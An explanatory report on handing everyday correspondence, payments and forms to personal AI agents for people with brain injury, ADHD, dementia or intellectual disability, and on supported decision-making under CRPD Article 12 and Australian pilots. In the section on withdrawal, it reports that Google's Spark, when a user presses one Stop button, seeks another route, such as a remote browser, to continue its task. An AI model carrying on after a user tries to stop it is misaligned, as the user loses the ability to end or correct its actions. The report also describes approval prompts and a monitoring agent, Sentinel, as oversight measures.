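# Delegating everyday planning, correspondence and errands to AI agents while keeping control

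## What is being handed over when an AI agent runs someone's everyday tasks?

A personal AI agent is a program that a person connects to their email, calendar and payment card so that it can answer messages, book trains, fill in forms and pay bills for them. By late 2026 Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had one. The companies aim them mostly at busy people, but brain injury, ADHD, dementia and intellectual disability make the same chores hard. People with those conditions, and people who cannot see a letter or a screen, have long relied on diaries, alarms, relatives and paid assistants to get them done. Researchers have studied how this affected people's say over their own lives. They have only begun to study AI agents, so many conclusions about delegating daily life to software still rest on the older research.

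### The abilities an errand needs

Executive function is the psychologists' name for the mental abilities a person uses to start, plan, order, remember, monitor and correct their own actions. Lists of its parts vary. Six of them matter here, and getting one form into the post needs all six:

- Starting: getting from "I should do that" to picking up the pen. Clinicians call this initiation.
- Planning: working out what steps the job has and which comes first.
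- Working memory: holding something in mind while using it, like a reference number on its way from a letter to a web page.
- Prospective memory: remembering to do something at the right later time, such as catching Thursday's post.
- Inhibition: holding back a response that comes quickly and is wrong, like sealing the envelope after the easy questions.
- Self-monitoring: noticing how the job is going, including that page four is still blank.

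Acquired brain injury, which is damage after birth from a blow, a stroke, an infection or a lack of oxygen, often affects several of these at once. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Assistive Technology for Executive Function Support* (Bould, Tate and colleagues, 2023) lists prospective memory, flexibility, judgement, insight, planning and starting tasks among the common difficulties. People with ADHD tend to have trouble starting, holding back and keeping track of time, though they often know what the job is and could do each step of it. Dementia gets worse over the years. In Alzheimer's disease, memory for recent events and intentions usually fails early, while some rarer dementias damage judgement and inhibition first. Intellectual disability dates from childhood and usually affects working memory, planning, reading, number skills and abstract language, so a form may be hard both to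 understand and to finish. People with the same diagnosis differ a great deal.

### Agents and delegation

From here on, "agent" means an AI system that takes actions for a user. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes two parts. A language model proposes what to do next. The software around it, which the survey calls a harness, gathers the relevant messages and files, carries out the proposed action and feeds the result back to the model. This loop repeats until the job is finished, and it separates an agent from a chatbot, which can help someone word an email. An agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026).

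Delegation means giving another party authority to carry out a task, with some discretion over how. Setting an alarm clock isn't delegation, because the clock has no discretion. Someone who tells an agent to "deal with the benefit form" lets it decide which old letters to draw on, how to describe a bad day, and whether to ask about a missing answer.

Xu and colleagues divide delegated work into three stages: the requester states what they want, the agent acts, and a person or system checks the result against the request. They also call the agent "accountable for the result", which fits office software better than home life, where the claimant loses the money if an agent submits a claim form with mistakes. Checking the result is also harder at home than in a laboratory. In AndroidWorld, one of the test suites they describe, a messaging task counts as complete only when the intended message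 appears in the phone's database. At home there is usually no such test, so the user has to check the result.

### Five levels of help

A hypothetical man lives alone some years after a brain injury. His inbox is fairly ordinary. In one week he receives about 60 messages, three of which matter: a disability-benefit form due back in ten days, an invitation from his sister, and an invoice from a nonexistent company for a boiler service he never had.

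An AI agent can help a person with everyday tasks at five levels. It can remind the person that something needs doing. It can suggest what to do and in what order. It can draft a reply or fill in a form and leave the rest to the person. It can prepare everything, wait for consent and then act. Or it can act first and report afterwards.

| Level | Benefit form | Sister's invitation | False invoice |
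|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | An alert says the form is due on Friday. He finds it, fills it in and sends it. | An alert says he has not replied. | An alert says a payment is due, which makes the fraud look like a duty. |
| Suggest | The agent puts the form at the top of the list and proposes an hour on Tuesday morning. | It points out that he is free that day and proposes saying yes. | It proposes paying, or proposes ignoring the message if it has spotted the fraud. |
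| Draft | It fills in the answers from last year's form. He reads, changes and sends them. | It writes a warm acceptance for him to edit. | It sets up a payment for him to make, or writes a query to the sender. |
| Act after approval | It shows him the finished form and submits it when he agrees. | It shows him the reply and sends it when he agrees. | It shows him the payee and the amount and pays when he agrees. |
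| Act and report | It submits the form and tells him so. | It accepts, adds the date to his calendar and tells him so. | It pays and tells him so, or files the message as junk. |

He hands over a different part of the work at each level in the table. A reminder takes over only prospective memory. Suggestions take over much of the planning. A draft saves him from starting with a blank page, which for many people is the whole obstacle, and also spares his working memory. An agent that acts after approval also finishes the task, so he only has to decide whether to approve it. At the last level he gives up that decision too, and can only notice afterwards what the agent has done.

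Most of the research on devices belongs in the top row. Bould and colleagues found that most studies of technology for executive difficulties were about prospective memory, and that the best evidence came from a few randomised trials of reminders. A typical system is Sofihub, an Australian home hub that plays recorded prompts to shower, take medication or put the rubbish out, either at set times or when a sensor picks up movement. An agent with access to a mailbox could send the wrong form to a government office, which Sofihub cannot do, so good results with reminders are not evidence that such an agent would work well.

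The columns differ as much as the rows. He loses out if nobody fills in the form, so the agent can help most there. But last year's answers may say that he can cook for himself when he no longer can, and only someone who knows his present life would notice. The invitation involves little money, and the agent has almost nothing to go on. His calendar shows that Saturday is free, but not that crowded rooms exhaust him or that he and his sister quarrelled at Easter. The invoice is the only item that a good agent may judge better than he does, but a bad agent would pay a fraudster faster than he could.

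### What the agents of late 2026 do

All four companies' agents do much more than send reminders. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an app that sends a brief each morning, watches the user's connected accounts through the day and gets in touch only when something needs attention. Anthropic opened it in October as a preview, with a waiting list for paying subscribers in the United States, and says it built the app for "professionals and small business owners". OpenAI's agents, called dots, are more widely available. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that subscribers worldwide to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan could have one. Its examples cover both work and home. In one household example, a dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill. In another, it sees that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it and starts a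 refund request once the user approves.

Google's agent, Gemini Spark, can search and summarise email threads, label them, archive newsletters, unsubscribe from lists, and draft, forward and answer messages, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. It can also respond to calendar invitations and book, move or cancel events. Google designed Spark to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending communications, changing the user's data, making purchases and submitting web forms. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Duet asks before it sends potentially sensitive messages, makes payments or deletes information, and that the request shows the action, the recipients and the content. According to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026),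 Meta's Muse draws up a plan and carries it out once the user authorises it, and a second agent, Sentinel, watches for steps the user has not approved.

The companies are strictest about money. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the buyer reviews the items, sees the total, chooses a card and then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Duet needs new approval for each payment, and Anthropic bars it from trading securities or moving money between bank accounts even if the user approves. Spark may stop and have the user type in the card details. Under any of these rules, the man would be asked to consent to paying the false invoice, and the outcome would depend on his response.

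So these agents handle payments and much outgoing mail at the fourth level, and much of the searching, sorting and watching at the fifth. That boundary will probably move, since Steele writes that OpenAI's goal is to eventually give the agents more control over purchases. These accounts are mostly developers' descriptions of what they designed, not measurements of how the agents behave, let alone how they behave for someone with a brain injury.

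### Checking is executive work too

Google's help page says, "Your active supervision is the most important way to protect against risk". It asks users to check on a task regularly, review each confirmation request carefully, and watch more closely when the task is important or the information is sensitive. This advice is sensible, but the supervision it asks for consists of executive tasks.

Xu and colleagues define the check on an agent's work as a function of five things: what the requester asked for, how things stood at the start, what the agent did, how things stand now, and what it produced. To check his benefit form properly, the man has to remember to look at it, which takes prospective memory. He has to keep his request and the facts of his own week in mind while he reads, which takes working memory. He also has to wait until he has finished before approving the form, and notice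 that the answer about cooking describes last year. He was already short of these abilities. The people who gain most from delegating may therefore be the worst placed to supervise the result, and this problem underlies most of the hard questions about agents for disabled users.

Recognising that a letter is wrong is often easier than writing one. Someone with ADHD who has put off a reply for three weeks may read a draft and see at once that the tone is off, so delegation leaves them only the easy part. Checking is hardest when injury or dementia has damaged a person's insight, the ability to see their own difficulties, because they can miss an error without knowing that they tend to miss errors.

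More requests for approval will not solve this by themselves. Anthropic, in a passage Pogorelec quotes, says that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", and it was writing about an app for professionals. The design of each request also matters. In a demonstration on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the agent fills in a county health-permit form for a café owner and presents the $640 fee for payment, in a request labelled as expiring in eight minutes. That is plenty of time for a café owner at a desk, but it may be too short for a man who needs to find the letter, read it twice and ring his sister.

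Avoiding risky tasks does not solve the problem either. Google advises users not to schedule tasks that involve information they find sensitive. A disability-benefit form consists almost entirely of such information, including the claimant's diagnosis and income and what they cannot do in the bathroom. A claimant who followed the advice could delegate newsletters but would have to complete the form without the agent's help.

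### What counts as keeping control

If the man cannot make every check, control has to mean something else. As a working definition, a user has meaningful control when their wishes shape what the agent does and they can notice, correct and end it. This definition has four parts. Direction means he can say what he wants early enough for it to count, for instance that he will go to his sister's if it is only family. Noticing means he finds out what the agent did in a form he can take in, unlike a log of 60 entries. Correction means he can put a result right while that is still possible, before the ten days run out. Withdrawal means he can take back one task or all of them, and the agent then stops.

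The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical account with two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of the situation. Tracing requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. Direction is tracking narrowed to one user's wishes. Tracing is less useful to the man with the inbox, because an engineer at the company could satisfy it while he never learned that his form was submitted incorrectly. That is why the other three parts of the definition belong to the user. He can still decide with help he has chosen,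 an arrangement that lawyers call supported decision-making.

On paper, the products offer all four. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what a dot does on its own, review its work, change its direction and can pause it at any time. But users may not be able to use a control they have, and withdrawal is the clearest example. Pressing Stop in the Chrome side panel stops only Spark's browsing. The agent then looks for another way to continue the task, possibly through a browser on a remote computer. To cancel the task, the user has to press a different Stop button in Spark's own text box. Google warns that users may not be able to stop a scheduled task at all if it runs while they are offline. Disconnecting an app from Duet ends new access but leaves whatever is already in the agent's memory. A patient reader of help pages can work this out, but someone who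 presses the first Stop button they find will think they have cancelled the task when the agent may still be working on it.

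## When does a person who relies on help still count as the one deciding?

The man with the inbox can approve his benefit form by pressing a button, but if he lost track of it at page three, it is unclear whether the claim is his own decision. Lawyers, families and disabled people's organisations were arguing about similar cases involving guardians, relatives and paid assistants long before anyone could give the form to an AI agent. They still disagree about how much a person can leave to a helper before the decision becomes the helper's.

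### From guardians to supporters

Courts that find an adult unable to make decisions have traditionally appointed a guardian to decide for them, which lawyers call substitute decision-making. The guardian usually decides according to the person's "best interests", meaning what an outsider judges to be good for them. In supported decision-making, as Series and Nilsson explain in the legal commentary *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), the person controls who helps and how, and has the final say. A supporter might explain a letter in plain words, talk through the options or pass the decision on to a bank.

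A 1971 UN declaration presented guardianship as a right of people with intellectual disabilities, meant to protect their well-being. Later UN texts added hearings, expert evidence and appeals. Critics quoted by Series and Nilsson called the result "an ever more perfect and safeguarded process of loss". They wanted the law to focus on what help each person needed to make decisions, rather than on who should lose the power to make them.

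### What Article 12 requires

That view shaped Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UN adopted in 2006. The article has five paragraphs:

1. Disabled people are persons before the law everywhere.
2. They have the same legal capacity as everyone else, in every part of life.
3. States must give them access to the support they may need to use it.
4. Any measure that affects legal capacity needs safeguards. It must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", be free of conflict of interest and undue influence, last as short a time as possible and undergo regular independent review.
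5. Disabled people have an equal right to own and inherit property, control their own money and borrow.

Legal capacity is the legal standing to hold rights and make binding decisions. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities distinguishes it from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions. Almost all legal systems make legal capacity depend in some way on mental capacity. In England and Wales, for example, the test under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether someone can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. A person with memory problems might fail this test on a bad afternoon because they can't retain the information.

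The Committee, the expert body that monitors the convention, rejects all such tests as grounds for removing legal capacity. It argues that states discriminate against disabled people in applying them, and that the tests depend on an assessor accurately judging what is going on in another person's mind. It holds that every adult has legal capacity whatever their skills, a position known as universal legal capacity, so poor decision-making skills are a reason to offer support but never to take the decision away.

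The Committee also replaces "best interests" with "will and preferences". Someone helping a man with a brain injury decide about a crowded party would therefore ask whether he wants to see his sister there, rather than whether the party is good for him. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the helper must act on the "best interpretation" of their will and preferences.

Undue influence is, broadly, pressure or steering that replaces the person's wishes with the helper's. The Committee looks for fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation in how the two deal with each other. It adds that protection against undue influence must leave people free to take risks and make mistakes.

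Only some of the tasks in an inbox involve legal capacity. Paying an invoice or claiming a benefit has legal effects, but accepting a sister's invitation normally doesn't. The principle still applies to the invitation, because the Committee reads Article 12 together with the convention's right to live independently, which includes control over everyday life.

### May anyone still decide for someone else?

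The Committee says that states must abolish substitute decision-making, and that offering support alongside guardianship is not enough. In 2014 it listed three features of a substitute regime: the law removes a person's legal capacity, even for one decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will; and decisions are based on the person's "objective" best interests. A later correction to *General comment No. 1* changed the "and" in this list to "or", so any one of the three is enough. The Committee has since kept this position. The International Disability Alliance's *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2025) shows it telling Finland and Canada in 2025 to eliminate substitute decision-making, and asking the European Union to press its member states to replace it.

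Many states read the treaty differently, and its wording does not settle the matter. Series and Nilsson trace this ambiguity to the negotiations, where many governments wanted to keep guardianship for exceptional cases and an alliance of disabled people's organisations refused. The chairman asked the alliance whether "100 per cent support" was really substitute decision-making. Its representative answered that the need would fall to 99 per cent, then 98, and so on. The negotiators settled on wording that each side could read as supporting its position. Canada, the Netherlands, Australia, Poland, Egypt, Estonia, Singapore and Norway then declared that they understood Article 12 to permit substitute decisions, guardianship or the removal of legal capacity. By 2018 no state had abolished substitute decision-making entirely.

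Scholars also disagree. Dhanda, who took part in the negotiations, concedes that the text does not prohibit substitute decisions but argues that readers should take account of the campaign behind it. Martin and colleagues reply that no state's representative explicitly called for abolishing such decisions. Others defend tests of mental capacity by arguing that they can apply to anyone, such as a heart patient made delirious by a drug reaction. Series and Nilsson find this comparison weak because the delirium passes in days, while the campaigners were objecting to years of guardianship, forced treatment and life in institutions, which seldom happen to people without disabilities.

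Series and Nilsson also point out that people who depend on others have their choices watched, so their bad decisions are more likely to set off an assessment. They do not discuss software, but an AI agent could make this worse. A log of every purchase and unanswered letter would help a relative who wanted to prove that someone could not cope.

Three kinds of case test both positions. In the first, nobody can discern what the person wants, as when they are in a coma. The Committee would then rely on the best interpretation of their will and preferences, and it counts this as support. Critics say it is still substitution. Series and Nilsson doubt that a patient who recovered would regard such a decision as their own, especially if it was wrong. Many scholars prefer to say openly that the supporter decided, because the supporter then owes the person fiduciary duties, which are legal duties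 of loyalty. That description seems better, since it also lets the person know whom to hold responsible.

Sometimes a person's wishes conflict. Someone with severe anorexia may want to live but not want to eat. Szmukler, a psychiatrist, argues that a person's "will" consists of deep and fairly stable values, and can differ from what the person strongly prefers at the moment. *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons* accordingly holds that instructions written in advance should be able to override present preferences. But a helper who picks out the "authentic" wish is judging the inner workings of someone's mind, which the Committee objected to in capacity tests. Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake try to avoid this by presuming, when in doubt, that the person meant to do what they did.

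A manipulative supporter poses a harder problem. Safeguards must respect the person's will, but the wishes a manipulated person expresses can't be assumed to be their own. Legal doctrines such as duress mostly cancel a transaction afterwards, when someone who has noticed the problem asks, and a person who trusts the manipulator won't ask. The Committee therefore requires a way for third parties to challenge a supporter. Kohn and Blumenthal, who reviewed the research, could not rule out that supported decision-making disempowers people by making undue influence easier.

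The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, since both accept that somebody must sometimes decide for a person who cannot express a wish. They mainly disagree about whether anyone may overrule a clear "no" because the person does not understand what they are refusing.

### Directing help

Disabled activists in Berkeley, California, founded a Center for Independent Living in 1972, and the movement that grew from such centres held that people can rely on help and still be independent if they direct that help. A woman who cannot use her hands can still tell an assistant what to cook and how much chilli to add. She hires and trains the assistant and can dismiss them, so she controls the meal without cooking it herself. By this standard, a person who hands correspondence to an agent remains just as independent as long as they direct the agent.

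One objection is that people can direct only what they understand. The woman knows what she ordered and can taste the result, but the man with the inbox might tell an agent to "sort out my benefits" without knowing that a claim for one would end another. The agent would then be choosing which benefit he gets.

Yet nobody understands everything they direct. People with no disability sign tax returns they could not have prepared. The man may not understand the benefit rules but may still know that he wants enough money to keep his flat and does not want a stranger coming round to assess him. Good helpers can put the choice in those terms. They can also help a person understand more. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons* describes research in which people with dementia benefited from fewer options, short phrases, time to think and reminders of what they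 had already heard.

So there is a limit to what a person can direct at a given moment, and it depends on the quality of the help. The objection is strongest when only the helper knows there was a choice. The woman in the kitchen can ask for less chilli next time, but the man will not ask about a benefit he has never heard of.

### Deciding together

Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that hardly anyone decides alone. People form their views in conversation with partners, friends and experts, and on these accounts that does not make their decisions any less their own.

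In *Supported Decision Making with People at the Margins of Autonomy*, Peterson, Karlawish and Largent (2022) imagine Jane, who has moderate symptoms of dementia. A doctor offers her a new Alzheimer's drug that may improve her daily functioning but could cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain. Her husband John takes notes and rings the doctor with questions. They discuss it over coffee and on walks, and their daughter joins in. At the next appointment Jane glances nervously at John, who mouths "It's OK", and she declines the drug. Under the traditional doctrine of informed consent, this would count as Jane's decision, made with help. Peterson and colleagues accept that this view may satisfy the law, but they think it leaves out how three people reached the decision over several days.

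Jane's glance could be a request for reassurance or for permission. A relational account needs some way to tell the difference, and McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, propose one. They ask whether the helper dominates the person, meaning that the helper could commit them to something without regard to their "evaluative perspective". This is the stable set of attachments, dislikes, interests and habits through which someone deals with the world, whether or not they can put it into words. A person endorses a decision, on this account, when three conditions hold:

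- The helper can justify it publicly in terms of the person's evaluative perspective.
- The person has had a chance to contest both the decision and the helper's role.
- Nobody can interpret the person as contesting it.

McCarthy and Howard add that the person should have regular chances to confirm that they still want the helper, and should be able to refuse a helper without giving reasons. They were writing about medical decisions for people with intellectual disabilities, including some who hardly speak.

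Silvers and Francis want a helper to work like an artificial limb, carrying out part of the person's thinking and adding nothing of its own. McCarthy and Howard disagree, because people often trust a helper for the qualities this would remove, such as judgement, shared history and affection. They prefer to compare the helper to an octopus's arm, which explores with some discretion under the authority of the brain. This comparison also fits everyday delegation better, since a helper told to find a suitable train has to judge what "suitable" means.

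The non-domination test handles the objection about understanding better than the idea of directing help does. The man need not understand the benefit rules if his sister can justify each answer by what he cares about and he has a real chance to object. But someone who does not know that a decision is being made cannot contest it, and his silence looks the same as agreement. McCarthy and Howard try to address this by requiring helpers to draw out objections and by relying on third parties, such as a social worker, to raise objections of their own.

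The person still needs some understanding of the decision. Series and Nilsson note that even Brosnan and Flynn, who try to base consent on a freely expressed will instead of a capacity test, suggest that misunderstanding could invalidate that consent. A reasonable minimum, though none of these authors puts it this way, is that the person knows a decision is being made, roughly what it would change in their life, and that they can refuse.

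### Three kinds of consent

Users of AI agents can consent in three ways. They consent at set-up when they connect a mailbox and choose what the agent may do. They consent to a specific act when they approve a payment or message. They also give continuing consent, without clicking anything, for as long as they know the agent is working, still want it to and can stop it.

None of these can replace the others. When the man sets up the agent in March, he cannot foresee what it will find in his inbox in October. When he approves a message, he does not also approve the agent's search through old hospital letters to write it. His continuing consent can lapse without outward sign, because he may forget that he has an agent. The Committee gives people the right to refuse support, and to change or end it at any time, but a person who has forgotten the arrangement cannot use that right.

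Dementia makes consent harder to time because cognition fluctuates as well as declining, so the ability to give meaningful consent can come and go, as Paul (2024) writes about dementia research. A "yes" on a good morning is weak evidence of consent a month later. McCarthy and Howard's regular reaffirmation would help. An agent could ask once a month, in plain words, whether the user still wants it to answer their mail, though repeating the question until the user says yes would be pressure. McCarthy and Howard's rule that a person can refuse a helper without giving reasons suggests that "stop" should take effect even on a bad day, when "yes" might not be enough to authorise something new.

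### When dementia changes what a person needs

Peterson and colleagues think supported decision-making suits people whose abilities change. They propose that the person and the supporter identify the areas of life in which the person wants help, decide what kind of help, and make an explicit agreement. Other bioethicists objected that little evidence shows formal agreements benefit anyone. Peterson and colleagues conceded the point for legal documents but kept the explicit agreement. They compare it to a promise because it sets expectations and breaking it betrays a trust.

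Because the agreement names areas and kinds of help, the two can revise it piece by piece. A woman in the early stages might want her daughter only to remind her of bills. Later she might ask her daughter to read each bill with her, and later still to pay the regular ones, while she still chooses her clothes, food and visitors without help.

*A Real Bucket of Worms*, a study of the views of people with dementia and their relatives, suggests a similar spectrum of support. Support begins by strengthening the networks a person already has. Supporters take a more active part if it eventually becomes impossible to find out what the person wants, or if the person's wishes may put them or others at "manifest and unreasonable risk of harm". Even then, supporters still seek the person's current wishes where they can. The proposal departs from the Committee's position because supporters could overrule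 a present wish to prevent harm.

A person who loses the ability to consent can still take part in decisions. Peterson and colleagues cite a study in which Karlawish and colleagues interviewed Alzheimer's patients in a drug trial. Those judged unable to consent took as much part in decisions about the research as those who could, provided the friend or relative accompanying them was involved.

It is harder to decide whose wishes to follow. Supporters sometimes work from a "life vision", a broad set of goals that guides daily choices. Families of adults with intellectual disabilities may construct most of it themselves. Someone who develops dementia at 75 usually has one already, so the supporter only has to maintain it. But carers and clinicians often speak of a "then self" and a "now self", and Peterson and colleagues leave open which one the life vision should belong to.

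Agents are likely to favour the "then self", because ten years of email provide plenty of evidence about the past and little about this week. A woman who for 30 years turned down every invitation to sing may now love the Thursday choir, but an agent that learned from her sent mail would still turn down such invitations for her.

### An AI agent as a helper

Most of these tests were written for human helpers, so applying them to an agent takes inference. Article 12 leaves room for this because it does not specify what form support must take, and the Committee's examples include understandable information from banks as well as trusted people. Series and Nilsson likewise treat supported decision-making, which relies on trusted helpers, as only one kind of support. An agent could therefore count as a form of support even if it doesn't fill the role of a trusted helper.

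*Transforming Perceptions* (2025), a review of generative AI and cognitive disability, argues that these systems could act as a "cognitive copilot" that helps with scheduling and budgeting, explains other people's messages to the user, and explains the user's wishes to other people. The argument is theoretical and does not come from a trial. An agent can explain a letter as often as the user needs and offer two options instead of nine, and the user can dismiss it without offending anyone or having to give reasons. It also does not stand to inherit the user's house, as a relative who helps with decisions might.

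An agent could meet other conditions only in part. It can justify an action in terms of what the user cares about, but a fluent justification may not reflect what led to the action. Its picture of the user may also come partly from other people's prejudices. *Transforming Perceptions* cites Gadiraju and colleagues, who held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people tried a chatbot. The chatbot often portrayed disabled people as passive, sad and lonely. It predates current agents, so the study identifies a risk but doesn't show how common the problem is now. An agent that had to guess a silent user's wishes could treat such a stereotype as the "best interpretation" of them.

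Conflicts of interest also remain. The agent has no stake in the user's money, but a company that earned a commission on purchases would. The Committee's signs of undue influence would not reliably reveal this kind of steering, because an agent that always lists the most expensive ticket first makes no threats, tells no lies and gives the user no reason to fear it.

An AI agent cannot be a trusted person in the sense Peterson and colleagues intend. They compare the agreement with a trusted person to a promise, which requires someone who can take on an obligation and keep it. A user may rely on an agent, and may even prefer it to an overbearing relative, but the user's agreement is with a company, which can replace the model or withdraw the service.

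Fiduciary duties raise the same problem. A human supporter who misuses someone's money can be taken to court, but an agent has no legal personality and no money to repay. Legislators could make agents legal persons. Series and Nilsson note that some jurisdictions have recognised animals as legal persons and that Bolivia has recognised "Mother Earth". But legal status alone would not recover a lost payment. In practice, the duties would have to fall on the company, or on a human supporter who agreed to oversee the agent.

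## What has happened when people shared decisions and tasks with human helpers?

Canada and Sweden gave decision supporters a legal role decades ago but produced little evidence of how the arrangement worked, as Douglas and Bigby (2018) point out in *Development of an evidence-based practice framework to guide decision making support*. Australian states and territories completed six small pilots between 2010 and 2015, mostly without any change in the law, in which people with cognitive disabilities worked on real decisions with a supporter. Most participants seem to have benefited, but it is much harder to say whether their decisions came closer to what they wanted, because almost nobody measured it.

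### The Australian pilots

The first program ran in South Australia from December 2010 to October 2012. The state's Office of the Public Advocate, which acts as guardian when nobody else suitable can, helped 26 people with brain injuries, intellectual disabilities, autism or neurological diseases. Each made an agreement with a relative or friend for the support they wanted with decisions about healthcare, housing and how they lived. According to the South Australian Office of the Public Advocate (2024), the design also included a monitor, another person who helped with the process and identified problems.

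Margaret Wallace, the independent evaluator, found that most participants benefited. They grew more confident and better at making decisions, and they had more people to turn to. The Queensland Office of the Public Advocate's *A journey towards autonomy*, which summarises her evaluation, reports that the trial missed its target of recruiting 20 people who would otherwise have had a guardian. Guardians struggled to take on the extra work, and people under public guardianship often had no friend or relative who could act as a supporter. Carney, a legal scholar, noted that the trial also left out people with dementia or mental illness and those in conflict with their families. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the people with the most to lose from guardianship.

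New South Wales ran its pilot in one area of Sydney in 2013 and 2014. Westwood Spice's *My life, my decision* (2015) is the independent evaluation. Twenty-six people joined, 22 of them with an intellectual disability, and six later withdrew. Nine had a state trustee managing their money. Nineteen supporters helped 16 participants, and about half of these supporters were paid care staff. The pilot's own staff, called facilitators, stood in as supporters for six more people. The other four left without having a supporter.

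One participant, whom the evaluators call Chantelle, lived in a group home and chose a care worker there as her supporter. Her purchases from the chemist went on a tab that the trustee paid. She decided she wanted to pay the bill herself, so the facilitator, her supporter and the trustee worked out a plan with her. She persuaded the chemist to bill her fortnightly, which made budgeting easier. She then noticed that toiletries cost less at the supermarket and started buying them there.

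The overall figures are encouraging but shaky. At follow-up, about two-thirds of participants said they made most or all of their financial decisions, up from one in five at the start. Nine said they were making decisions in new areas, six of them about money. But of the nine people with a state trustee, three reported making more financial decisions, three reported no change, one reported fewer and two did not answer. Participants said they had become more confident, while their supporters rated them as slightly less confident than before.

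Westwood Spice acknowledge that these data are limited. The first follow-up came only 12 to 16 weeks after people joined, different interviewers collected the answers at different stages, and only some participants had a helper beside them during the interview. The interviewers could not always explain what a "good decision" meant. There was no comparison group, and the people who withdrew had no follow-up interview.

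The pilot's clearest lesson was that written material was not enough. The organisers had expected booklets and worksheets to reduce the need for meetings, but facilitators had to spend a lot of time with people one to one, and Westwood Spice concluded that this work was crucial.

A trial with six participants in the Australian Capital Territory led to a similar view, that people's say over their lives was limited more by the support they received than by their ability to decide. The six pilots each involved 6 to 36 pairs of participants and supporters, and most participants had a mild intellectual disability. Bigby, Douglas and colleagues (2017) reviewed the pilots in *Delivering decision making support to people with cognitive disability* and judged that the evaluations lacked the depth and rigour needed for firm conclusions about outcomes or costs. The pilots had shown that such support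 was feasible, but also that supporters were hard to find. The reviewers suggested that some form of official authority might help supporters get other people to cooperate.

Later projects focused on people the early pilots had mostly missed. UNSW's *SDM2 Evaluation Plan* (2021) describes a second pilot funded by New South Wales, which covered financial decisions by people under financial management. In its *Supported Decision-Making Pilot project*, which ran until June 2024, South Australia's Office of the Public Advocate tried recording the wishes of people who had guardians.

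### The La Trobe framework

The pilots had based their training for supporters mainly on principle and professional experience. Douglas and Bigby, at La Trobe University in Melbourne, wanted an approach with more research behind it. They searched for studies published since 2000 and found 54 relevant to how people support decisions, 46 of them about intellectual disability and only eight about brain injury. Few were large or rigorous. The La Trobe group also ran seven studies of its own, using interviews and observation, with 52 adults with cognitive disabilities and 75 supporters.

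The resulting framework has seven steps. Here they are applied to the man with the inbox, whose sister has invited him to a party:

1. **Know the person.** The supporter learns what he likes, what he has been through and how his injury affects him. That includes his tiredness in crowded rooms and the quarrel at Easter.
2. **Identify and describe the decision.** This covers its scope, its deadline, its likely consequences and who should help. The question may be how long to stay as much as whether to go.
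3. **Understand his will and preferences.** He and the supporter think as widely as they can about the options. Perhaps he would like to see his sister but would rather she came to him.
4. **Refine the decision to take account of constraints.** Money, time, safety and other people now come in, but a supporter can question a constraint. A taxi home may cost too much until a neighbour offers a lift.
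5. **Consider who will make the decision.** He may make it alone, share it or, in some cases, have a substitute make it for him. He can plainly make this one himself.
6. **Reach the decision and the ones that follow from it.** If he goes, he has to choose a train and decide what to tell his sister about the noise. Each smaller decision goes back through the steps.
7. **Carry it out, with an advocate if necessary.** If his care service refuses to move a shift so that he can go, someone may have to argue with it.

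In practice the steps overlap and repeat, but their order matters because a supporter who starts with the taxi fare may never find out that the man wanted to see his sister alone. Step 5 allows a supporter to seek a guardian when the person faces serious harm or a conflict cannot be resolved, which is more permissive than the UN Committee's reading of Article 12.

Three principles apply throughout. Commitment means the supporter has a relationship with the person and upholds their rights. Orchestration means one supporter takes the lead and involves others who know the person in different ways. Reflection and review means supporters keep checking their own values and their stake in the outcome, and can explain their reasoning to someone else.

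### What training changed

A framework based on research may still make no difference to people's decisions. In 2018 Douglas and Bigby reported that two randomised trials were under way, one with supporters of people with intellectual disabilities and one with supporters of people with brain injuries. Supporters would either take the training or join a waiting list, and the researchers would follow them for a year. This is the right design for testing whether training works. The evaluations described below, from 2021 onwards, had no control group, and good controlled evidence on supported decision-making is still scarce.

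In one of them, 18 parents of adults with intellectual disabilities had a day of training in the framework, followed by up to six mentoring calls. Their sons and daughters were aged 19 to 39, with disabilities ranging from mild to profound. Researchers interviewed most of the parents several times between 2016 and 2020.

Many parents said the training had made them see how much they decided for their children. One mother realised that her daughter had a job because the mother had wanted her to have one. Another noticed that she thought of the obstacles before asking what her daughter wanted. Several parents described acting differently afterwards. One father's daughter struggled to get up for her nine o'clock day programme, so he thought she might prefer a later start and looked into one. He also began offering her his hand at bedtime and, if she did not take it, waiting a few minutes before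 offering it again. Some parents also thought their children had become more confident about saying what they wanted.

These accounts are believable, and their details are useful to anyone who has to support a decision. But the researchers interviewed parents about their support without watching them give it or interviewing their sons and daughters. The father may have been right about the late mornings, or his daughter may have disliked the day programme, the bus or being woken. Interviews like these can show what supporters notice, what they find hard and what they believe has changed, but not whether a decision matched the person's wishes.

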